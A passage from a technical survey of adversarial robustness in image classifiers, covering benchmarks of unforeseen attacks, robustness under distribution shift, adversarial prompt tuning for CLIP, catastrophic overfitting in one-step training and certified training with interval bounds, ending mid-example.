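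The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr used the result to check the claims of 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One method claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9, which implies that a classifier could reach 75% without rejection at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Such claims probably come from testing against weak attacks. The check can't catch every error. CCAT's original figure of 38.2% at 16/255 was far too high, but it passes the check because it implies only 38.2% at 8/255, which standard adversarial training already exceeds.

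### Limiting how much the features can change

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal asked when robustness to one set of changes guarantees robustness to a larger set. They divide the network into a feature extractor, h, and a final classifier. The variation of the features measures how far an attacker can move them:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Here T(x) contains every version of picture x that the attacker can produce, including x itself. S(x) is the smaller set used in training. The variation under T limits the extra loss that the new attack can cause:

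1. The worst loss within S is at least the loss on the original picture. The extra loss from T is therefore no more than the difference in loss between the attacker's best picture and the original.
2. Both of those pictures belong to T, so the distance between their features is at most the largest distance within T.
3. If the final classifier magnifies distances by at most σ, and the loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the output, the difference in loss is at most ρσ times that distance.

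Averaged over all pictures, this gives

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

If ρ and σ both equal 1 and the variation is 0.2, the unforeseen attack can add at most 0.2 to the average loss.

The trainer can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T, but can measure V(h, S). Reducing the second helps if it also limits the first, which requires what Dai and colleagues call an expansion function, a rule that caps the variation under T for any given variation under S and falls to zero with it. They therefore add the variation under S to the training objective:

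min over f of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

PGD finds the two pictures in the second term by changing both at once to push their features as far apart as possible. In the main experiments, h is the whole network, so the "features" are its class scores. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, a picture counts only if the network also withstands the training attack. The final column adds ReColorAdv and ℓ2 changes of length 1.

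| Training attack | λ | Clean | Training attack only | With ℓ∞ 12/255 | With warps | With all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

The ℓ2 network gained 11 points against all the attacks together and lost three points of clean accuracy, while the ℓ∞ network gained ten points but lost ten of clean accuracy. The penalty worked better when combined with PAT at an LPIPS limit of 0.5. It raised accuracy against ℓ∞, ℓ2, warp and colour attacks together from 2.1% to 24.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. Both results are slightly better than those of the network Laidlaw and colleagues trained on all four attacks. With a limit of 1, where PAT already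 did well, the penalty added only one point.

The bound isn't useful when no expansion function exists. Ordinary training is the clearest case, because S contains only the original picture and every network therefore has zero variation under S, however much its features change under attack. A similar problem could arise after adversarial training if the features barely respond to ℓ∞ changes but respond strongly to warps. Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors under ℓp attacks, provided that the extractor doesn't respond far more strongly in some directions than in others. For neural networks they have only measurements. In 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each training norm, variation under larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks stayed below a fairly shallow straight line. These measurements don't show that the line would hold for a different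 kind of attack.

Even where the bound applies, it can be too loose to predict the loss. It also limits only the extra loss from an unseen attack. For example, a network that gives the same answer to every picture is useless as a classifier, but it has no variation, so a new attack can't make it worse.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Defenders who choose their own test attacks can easily overestimate how well robustness generalises. Kang and colleagues designed ImageNet-UA to prevent this by reserving six attacks for testing: ℓ1, elastic warping, changes to an image's JPEG coefficients, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacks adjust the fog and snow to fool the network. Light snowflakes chosen this way fooled it more effectively than heavy random snow.

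Each attack comes in six strengths. A model's score for an attack is its total accuracy across the six strengths, divided by the total for networks trained on that attack, times 100. If those networks' accuracies add up to 300% and the model's add up to 150%, the model scores 50. The final score is the average across all six attacks.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. An undefended network scored 14.0 for robustness to attacks not used in training. Training on ℓ∞ changes of 4 brightness levels raised the score to 42.3, but training on 32 levels lowered it to 31.8, even though robustness to ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1 on a similar scale. Past a certain point, then, stronger ℓ∞ training improved resistance to ℓ∞ attacks but weakened resistance to others. ℓ2 training did best, with a score of 50.7.

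*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranked 16 CIFAR-10 models by both their average and their worst result, because a model can do well on average even if one attack nearly always succeeds against it. The benchmark has nine types of attack, including the three norms, warps, colour changes and perceptual attacks, at 20 strengths each. As in ImageNet-UA, the scores compare each model with models trained on the attack in question, which here are ResNet-18 networks.

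The best average score was 67.76, for a network trained on all three norms with extra data. The best worst-case score was 3.30, for PAT with the variation penalty. So the method that withstood four attacks on more than a quarter of pictures had almost no resistance to at least one of these 180 attacks. The 3.30 is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, though it is sometimes quoted as a robust accuracy of 3.30%. If the specialist for that attack had 50% accuracy, the model had 1.65%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing at random among the ten classes.

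Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best model averaged 38.48 against elastic attacks and 50.35 against StAdv. The usual ways of improving robustness gave mixed results. In networks trained with PAT, adding a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic attacks. Larger ResNets scored lower than smaller ones on both measures. The progress that data and scale have brought on a single norm therefore may not extend to attacks outside it.

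### Adapting to new attacks

If no network can resist every future attack, defenders could aim to recover quickly. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose this goal under the name adversarial resilience. A resilient defence has to meet four conditions:

- The network's error under known attacks stays below a limit, δₖ.
- Its error under a new attack stays below a looser limit, δᵤ.
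- Within a short time, Δt, an updated network brings the error under the new attack below δₖ as well.
- Accuracy on unaltered inputs stays high throughout.

Under the looser limit, the first people to use a new attack will often succeed. Suppose δᵤ is 80%, attackers send 1,000 altered pictures a day, and the update takes three days. The defence could make 2,400 mistakes and still meet the definition. That may be acceptable for an ad blocker, where a mistake lets one advertisement through, but not for a car that misreads a stop sign. The delay also depends on someone noticing the attack, which is hard if the altered inputs look normal.

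How quickly a defender can respond depends on what they learn about the attack. In the easier version of the problem, which Dai and colleagues call continual adaptive robustness, the defender learns how the new attack works and can use it to generate training examples. In the harder version, the defender has only the altered inputs that attackers have sent.

Existing results suggest that defenders can quickly adapt a model to an attack once it is public, which is easier than resisting the attack beforehand. Croce and Hein's joint-training method, E-AT, made an ℓ∞-trained network far more robust to ℓ1 attacks in about eight minutes. E-AT requires the attack's algorithm, so this result does not show how well a network resists an attack before training on it.

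Training a network to resist one kind of attack often makes it less resistant to another. A defender who updates a network after every new attack therefore has to keep training on the old ones too, and balancing resistance to all of them gets harder as the number of attacks grows.

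## Does robustness survive a change in the data?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. After a shift, an adversarially trained network may lose its robustness, even to the attack it was trained against. Adversarial training may also change the network's accuracy on the new data when there is no attack.

### Resistance to attack on shifted data

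In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models, 187 of them published and the rest their own. The benchmark has 23 data shifts. Eight are alternative test sets for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs or pictures of household objects in people's homes. The other 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, each at five strengths. Li and colleagues attacked the models with the same norm and budget as in training, using a faster substitute for AutoAttack that gives similar results.

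When the data shifted, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained on ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Some shifts caused much larger drops, such as 30 points for fog and 32 for low contrast among the ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10. The table shows five of these models, with the shifted results averaged over natural shifts and corruptions.

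| CIFAR-10 model | Clean, original data | Clean, shifted data | Robust, original data | Robust, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pang and co-workers, generated pictures | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 88.2% | 69.8% | 60.1% | 38.2% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Fast one-step training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

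Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop in robust accuracy. The top model withstands attacks on 76% of the pictures it classifies correctly in the original data, compared with 58% in the shifted data.

Li and colleagues stress that the most robust models lose the most, and conclude that progress brings diminishing returns under distribution shift. The top model in the table does lose more robust accuracy in percentage points than the bottom one, 26 compared with 18. But it keeps 63% of its robust accuracy, while the bottom model keeps 58%, so better models don't lose a larger share.

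For most shifts, a model's robustness on the original data closely predicts its robustness on the shifted data. A linear fit explains more than 90% of the variation between models (R² above 0.9). Croce and colleagues had seen the same tendency in RobustBench, but their analysis covered only 39 models and three shifts, according to the OODRobustBench website. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness under shift, so it can't replace measuring robustness directly.

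The line also gives a forecast for a model with perfect robustness on the original data:

predicted robustness under shift = slope × 100 + intercept

Li and colleagues obtained 66% for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, 71% with ℓ2 attacks and 43% for ImageNet. A line through only the top and bottom models in the table has a slope of about 0.7, so it rises from 44.4% at the top model to about 65% at perfect robustness on the original data, close to their first figure. That is probably too high, since some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer match their labels. If the practical ceiling on the original data is 90%, the same line gives about 58%. For fog on ImageNet the slope is only about 0.1, so ten more points of ordinary robustness would add about one point in fog.

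These ceilings hold only if future methods follow the same trend. The fit is weaker for noise, fog, contrast and some of the natural shifts, and weaker still without the poor models. The models that depart from the trend are therefore mostly good ones, so the forecast is least certain for the models that matter most.

Li and colleagues looked for methods that beat the trend by subtracting predicted robustness from measured robustness. Few methods beat it by much on shifted data. The variation penalty of Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal scored 1.7 points above the trend, compared with 0.2 for standard adversarial training on the same type of network. Three other methods beat the trend by 9 to 16 points, but only against unforeseen attacks on unshifted pictures. Vision transformers did best among the architectures. HAT, a training method that otherwise performs well, fell below the trend. Gaussian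 noise cut its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average of 9.

### Ordinary accuracy on corrupted pictures and field recordings

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on common corruptions, even though they change a picture much more than an ℓp attack does. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that the benefit depends on the budget. An undefended ResNet-18 classified 74.5% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. At the larger budget, the loss of accuracy on uncorrupted pictures cancels the benefit. Earlier groups had mostly tested published models trained with large budgets, which helps explain why many thought adversarial training was useless against corruptions.

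The gain was much smaller on larger pictures. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best adversarially trained network reached 48.4% on corrupted pictures, against 47.5% for an undefended one. Random noise is also a strong competitor. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every CIFAR-10 training picture, the network overfitted to that particular strength of noise and scored 80.5% on corruptions. Adding noise to only half of each batch fixed this and gave 85.0%, slightly more than the 83.4% of their best adversarially trained network. (The test corruptions include Gaussian noise, which favours this method.)

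Fog and low contrast are exceptions to the general benefit. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. The paper's proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low spatial frequencies, the gradual changes across a whole picture. Noise mostly alters high frequencies, the changes from one pixel to the next, so it disturbs the network less, but fog and contrast corruption alter the low frequencies the network now relies on.

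Adversarial training improved bird sound classifiers under a naturally occurring shift in the data. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on seven sets of recordings from unattended microphones, where species overlap and background noise is common. They measured class-mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't. Adversarial training raised the average from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The second network improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on a particularly noisy set from the PER collection, but it didn't improve on the easiest set, where it already scored 0.68.

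Heinrich and colleagues report that gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the better of their two training methods and 0.75 for the other, but with seven test sets such values could arise by chance. Their training also perturbed the weights, as in adversarial weight perturbation, while the baseline did not, so the attacked inputs may explain only part of the gains. The networks did not become very robust either. Both kept less than 1% of their performance under attacks on their classifications at half the training budget. As in the CIFAR-10 corruption experiments, adversarial training was more useful as a way of varying the training data than as a defence.

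### Misleading backgrounds

Some shifts change how a feature relates to the label. If most training photographs of waterbirds show water, a network can learn to recognise the water and then misclassify a duck on a lawn. The background is a spurious cue, while the bird itself provides the core features.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can strengthen this dependence. They compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with undefended ones. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of either the same class or a random class. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.7% in relative terms, and that of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 by 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks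 trained on ℓ2 attacks had a larger accuracy gap between the two kinds of background than undefended networks did, but only five of the ten trained on ℓ∞ attacks did.

Corruption benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because noise and blur affect the object and background alike, and a duck still appears in front of water. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, robust networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their ordinary accuracy. They lost more than that proportion on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

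A linear model shows why a defender might want to use the background. Suppose that one core feature and one background feature both equal the correct output in training. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each. Both choices are accurate, but an attacker with budget ε can move the output by different amounts:

| Attack | Core feature only | Half the weight on each |
|---|---|---|
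| ℓ1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

Against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, using both features forces the attacker to divide the budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so spreading the weight doesn't help unless the background feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third produces the same output, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift that output by only ε/3. Moayeri and colleagues derived these effects for a linear model with Gaussian data. The results on real networks agree in that ℓ2 training had the more consistent effect.

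### When perturbations help and when they harm

In January 2026, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out conditions under which the effect reverses. Their data have two labels, +1 and −1, and two features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious one agrees with probability ζ. Each feature has a Gaussian spread around +μ or −μ. How easy it is to read depends on its separability:

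m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

where Σ is the covariance of the spread. For a single number with variance 1, this is just μ².

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so they used a simpler procedure:

1. Find the best linear classifier for the unaltered training data.
2. Move every training example by ε in the direction that most hurts this classifier.
3. Find the best linear classifier for the altered data.
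4. Compare the two classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious feature is right only half the time.

ℓ2 perturbations brought no consistent benefit. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier did better over a broad range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, it did better only if the core feature was the easier one to read. If the spurious feature was easier, both kinds of perturbation did harm.

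Rough arithmetic with averages makes this plausible. Suppose the core feature has μ = 1, the spurious one has μ = 2, and an ℓ∞ attack takes 0.1 from each. With ζ = 0.7, the spurious feature averages 0.8 in the direction of the label, because it is wrong in 30% of examples. The attack removes 12.5% of that and 10% of the core signal, so the core feature becomes relatively more useful. With ζ = 0.95, the spurious average is 1.8 and the attack removes less than 6% of it, so the spurious feature becomes relatively more useful. If the two values of μ are swapped, the attack again makes the core feature relatively more useful, even at ζ = 0.95.

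Experiments on artificial data, including some in which Wang and colleagues recomputed the attack at every step, matched the theory, but all of them used linear classifiers and two features. Nobody has a good way to measure how separable "bird" and "water" are in real photographs, so the analysis can't yet be used to predict which case applies when training a model. It does show that adversarial training doesn't always have the same effect on spurious cues, which fits the mixed results for ℓ∞ networks on backgrounds.

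### Methods built for shifted data

Methods that improve accuracy on shifted data don't necessarily make a network resist attacks on that data. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's corruption ranking, and found that it classified 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but only 0.5% under attack. A network trained with a method by Kireev and colleagues, which uses small perturbations and a perceptual distance, scored 80.3% without an attack and 0.0% under attack. Training with perturbations small enough to help with corruptions gives practically no protection against attacks at 8/255.

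One attempt to make a network robust to both attacks and changes in the data used multi steepest descent, the joint attack of Maini and colleagues, with REx, which tries to make a network perform equally well across several domains, or sources of data. It treated each kind of attack as a domain. It reached 26.2% robust accuracy on shifted data, against 30.2% for standard adversarial training. Li and colleagues suggest using groups of pictures as the domains instead, which seems more sensible when the pictures are what will change.

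Robust domain adaptation assumes that the trainer has unlabelled pictures from the new setting, such as a hospital's new scanner. A simple version uses these pictures as the unlabelled pool for robust self-training. Its main weakness is that the shift makes the guessed labels less reliable. The top model in the table has 76% shifted accuracy, so about a quarter of its guessed labels would be wrong. The TRADES loss would limit the damage from these errors, as it does with other extra pictures.

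The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. Robust self-training works well with extra pictures similar to the originals, but this doesn't show that it works after a large shift. The models in *OODRobustBench* were trained on a single source of data, so its results neither support nor rule out adaptation. However, Li and colleagues found that unlabelled pictures can help in judging robustness. The rate at which two robust models agree on attacked pictures from the original data predicts the rate for shifted ones, with an R² of 0.99 for newly collected CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.95 for impulse noise. A trainer could therefore estimate how much robustness a model has lost after a shift before paying anyone to label the new data.

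### Classes that were not in the training set

New classes are the hardest shift, because adversarial training protects the boundaries between the original classes, and new classes need different boundaries. An ordinary classifier can't name a class outside its list, so the best it can do is respond with low confidence. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks were generally worse than undefended ones at recognising pictures from other datasets as unfamiliar.

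A vision-language model such as CLIP labels a picture by picking the class whose description (e.g. "a photo of a dog") best matches it, so adding a class only requires its name. There are two main ways to train such a model adversarially. The first adjusts the network's weights on attacked pictures, as in a version of CLIP called TeCoA. The second, adversarial prompt tuning, takes less compute. It freezes the picture and text encoders, replaces the words "a photo of a" with a short list of adjustable numbers, and trains those numbers on attacked pictures.

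Chen, Zhuang and colleagues reported in *Learning What Not to Learn* (August 2026) that prompt tuning can steadily worsen robustness on new classes. They split the classes of each dataset into two groups, tuned the prompt on 16 pictures from each class in one group, and tested it on both. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the loss under attack stayed stable or fell for the training classes but rose for the new ones. The gap between the losses on attacked and clean pictures also stayed nearly constant for the training classes but kept growing for the new ones. This pattern occurred at every learning rate and training length they tried. It differs from ordinary robust overfitting, which appears on new pictures of the same classes.

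They blame shortcuts, features that defeat the attack on the training classes but mean nothing for others. Their remedy, ADAPT, trains extra "decoy" prompts to absorb the shortcuts:

1. Attack a batch of pictures, using the main prompt.
2. Pick one decoy at random. Train it to classify the attacked pictures while moving its text features away from those of the handwritten prompt.
3. Train the main prompt on the same pictures, with a penalty for straying from the handwritten prompt and another for pointing in the same direction as the decoy.
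4. After training, discard the decoys.

The table gives averages over 11 datasets under a 100-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. All the tuned versions start from TeCoA. FAP and the last version of ADAPT also tune prompts in the image encoder.

| Method | Training classes, clean | Training classes, robust | New classes, clean | New classes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no tuning | 44.51% | 14.62% | 42.16% | 16.14% |
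| Standard prompt tuning (APT) | 58.62% | 27.40% | 30.13% | 10.96% |
| ADAPT | 60.04% | 27.48% | 38.98% | 15.65% |
| FAP | 58.00% | 27.96% | 39.77% | 16.17% |
| ADAPT, text and image prompts | 56.82% | 28.52% | 41.39% | 17.76% |

Standard tuning nearly doubled robustness on the training classes but cut it by a third on new classes. ADAPT recovered most of that loss but still fell slightly short of the untuned model. Only the version with image prompts clearly beat the untuned model, by 1.6 points. The decoys account for only part of the recovery. Without the penalty that separates the main prompt from them, robustness on new classes was 13.16%, so staying close to the handwritten wording accounts for nearly half of the improvement over standard tuning.

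Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack against ADAPT. It uses the decoys to find the three wrong classes that shortcuts most strongly favour, then attacks towards each of them. Robust accuracy fell from 27.48% to 23.62% on the training classes and from 15.65% to 13.66% on the new ones. The 13.66% is still above the 10.96% that standard tuning scored under the weaker attack, so ADAPT keeps its advantage over standard tuning. They ran the adaptive attack only on the text-prompt version of ADAPT, so the other version's 1.6-point lead has not had a comparable test.

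A larger model helped far more than any change in tuning. With a bigger image encoder, untuned TeCoA withstood attacks on 40.04% of pictures from new classes, averaged over ten of the datasets. Standard tuning again lowered this, to 32.47%, and ADAPT brought it back up to 38.01%. CLIP's original training set of about 400 million captioned pictures probably included many of these "new" classes, so the experiments test whether robustness carries over to classes that the model has probably seen but was not trained to defend.

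## Can the training problem be solved well enough to guarantee robustness?

Every robust accuracy reported so far was measured against specific attacks, and a better attack could lower it. A guarantee requires knowing the highest loss that any allowed change to the input can cause. This is the inner maximum in the adversarial training objective, so computing it exactly would improve both training and testing.

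### Why nobody computes the worst case exactly

For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the worst change to an input. Finding it is far harder for a deep network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that show this difficulty. In each, a network with one hidden layer represents a logic formula with clauses such as "A or B or not C". The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

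A ReLU network can encode a logic formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or not C", a hidden unit that computes ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. If the network has one such unit per clause and outputs 1 minus their sum, the output reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Two more units per variable can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. An attacker trying to raise the output to 1 then has to find values that satisfy the formula, and a tester trying to rule out such an attack has to prove that no such values exist. This problem, 3-SAT, is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the formula.

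PGD avoids the difficulty by returning a single altered picture. The loss on that picture can't exceed the worst-case loss, but it may be far below it. Other methods calculate limits on the network's outputs and overestimate the loss:

loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. This is risky, because a low value on the left puts no limit on the worst-case loss.

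### Defences that only defeat the attack

Training can lower the loss that an attack finds without making the network robust, a failure called gradient masking. Suppose a one-step attack always changes each pixel of a picture by the maximum allowed, 8 brightness levels. Along that direction, the loss is 0.3 at the original picture, 3.0 after 4 levels and 0.1 after 8. The attack finds a loss of 0.1, so training appears to have succeeded, but an attacker who stops halfway fools the network.

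*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case of this problem in a ResNet-18 trained on one-step attacks. At the end of training, the model correctly classified 75.43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 94.22% of the same images under the one-step attack. The one-step attack had stopped working, but ten steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 1.49%, and one of the attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to zero.

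Masking can also mislead testers who use many attack steps. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence from 2018, trains a network to give similar class scores to a picture and its attacked copy. Bai and colleagues list its ImageNet accuracy as 27.90% under ten steps of PGD at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. They also cite a re-examination by Engstrom and colleagues, also from 2018, as evidence that the original version was not useful because its training objective was wrong. The rejection method CCAT also lost much of its apparent robustness to an adaptive attack, one designed specifically against it.

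### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Training on a weak attack is tempting because it takes less computation. A one-step attack needs only one extra pass per weight update. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that training for 100 epochs takes about two hours with PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours with the best methods that use two passes per update.

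Training with the plain one-step attack risks catastrophic overfitting. When Pan trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In repeat runs the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21, and frequent checkpoints showed that the steepest part of the drop lasted about 75 batches.

Ordinary training records do not show this failure. Over 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, so a quick check with a few small steps would also have missed the failure. The cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two had become unrelated. In finer measurements, the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which is less than one epoch's warning.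 The images that lost robustness first tended to be those the network had classified by the smallest margin.

Researchers have proposed several causes, which may describe parts of the same process:

- The one-step attack stops finding harmful changes as the loss becomes more curved, so the network in effect trains on clean pictures.
- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. Here the trigger would be the pattern that the attack leaves in a picture. That fits the network that did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones.
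- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsed network has forgotten nearly all the features that several classes share. This could be a consequence of the collapse instead of its cause.

Pan examined why training doesn't restore lost robustness. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, so Pan moved in small steps from this average to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, but 69 to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Training changes the weights only to reduce this loss, so almost nothing moves them back towards the robust average.

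Pan also suggests that random noise moves the weights away from the robust region. This is less certain, because the measurements come from plain one-step training, where Pan reports that the drift has a consistent direction.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign in 2020 to keep the one-step attack accurate. A single step works well only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction across the allowed region. GradAlign therefore adds a penalty of one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the picture and the gradient at a random point nearby. The penalty is 0 if the directions agree and 1 if they are at right angles.

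*SORA* (2026) describes later methods that add more noise, adapt the step size or penalise other signs of collapse. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over several runs. The trainer keeps the checkpoint that does best under PGD on held-out images, so a run that collapses late can still produce a usable network.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
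| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| One step, plain | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| One step, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method (2026) | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

PGD with weight averaging is the fairest baseline for one-step methods, because their protocol also averages the weights. The best one-step methods now match this baseline, and Pan's method takes about half as long as PGD training.

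Reliability is still a problem. Pan's method penalises differences between a network's scores on clean and attacked images, and two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with this penalty alone. Pan then added a rule that resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. None of the four runs with this rule collapsed, but the rule is sensitive to its threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final robust accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and gave 7.94%.

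Four successful runs are also too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared, so nothing triggered the rule.

### Separate goals for the attacker and the trainer

Robey and colleagues raise a more basic objection to adversarial training, which is that the attacker and the trainer use the same loss. This is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The attack is meant to cause a wrong answer, but the change with the highest loss need not cause one.

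Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two altered pictures. On the first, the network gives the correct class 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each, so its answer is still right, with a loss of 2.21. On the second, it gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%, so its answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first picture and misses the one the network gets wrong.

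Robey and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that sharing the loss removes all guarantees of robustness. If the exact maximum of the cross-entropy were below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct class would always keep more than half of the probability, so no allowed change could cause a misclassification. A higher maximum leaves the question open, as the first picture shows.

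Their remedy gives each side its own goal:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + δ\*, y) ]

where δ\* maximises, over allowed δ and wrong classes j, fⱼ(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

Here f_y is the network's score for the correct class and fⱼ its score for class j. The difference is positive exactly when class j beats the correct one. Cross-entropy remains suitable for the trainer, because pushing it down also limits the number of mistakes. The method, BETA, works as follows:

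1. For each wrong class, run a separate attack that raises the difference between that class's score and the correct one.
2. Keep the altered picture with the largest difference.
3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on that picture.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. All three methods used ten-step attacks in training. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

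| Training method | PGD, 40 steps: best | PGD, 40 steps: last | APGD: best | APGD: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD) | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

BETA almost eliminated the late decline in robustness but didn't raise the peak, so stopping standard adversarial training early gives about the same robustness. BETA also needs nine attacks per picture on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Robey and colleagues see the smaller decline as evidence that the shared loss causes robust overfitting. But Dong, Liu and Shang saw similar overfitting when they trained on a fixed set of attacked pictures, so the shared loss can't be the whole cause.

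In tests on nine published networks, 30 steps of BETA without restarts came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's result. But BETA is still an attack, so it can't prove that an image is safe.

### Proving robustness with intervals

Certified training minimises an upper limit on the worst-case loss. Most current methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates layer by layer the range of values each unit can take. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer.

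Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, each of which an attacker may move by 0.1. It has two hidden units, and the margin m is the correct class's score minus the wrong one's:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), m = h₁ − h₂

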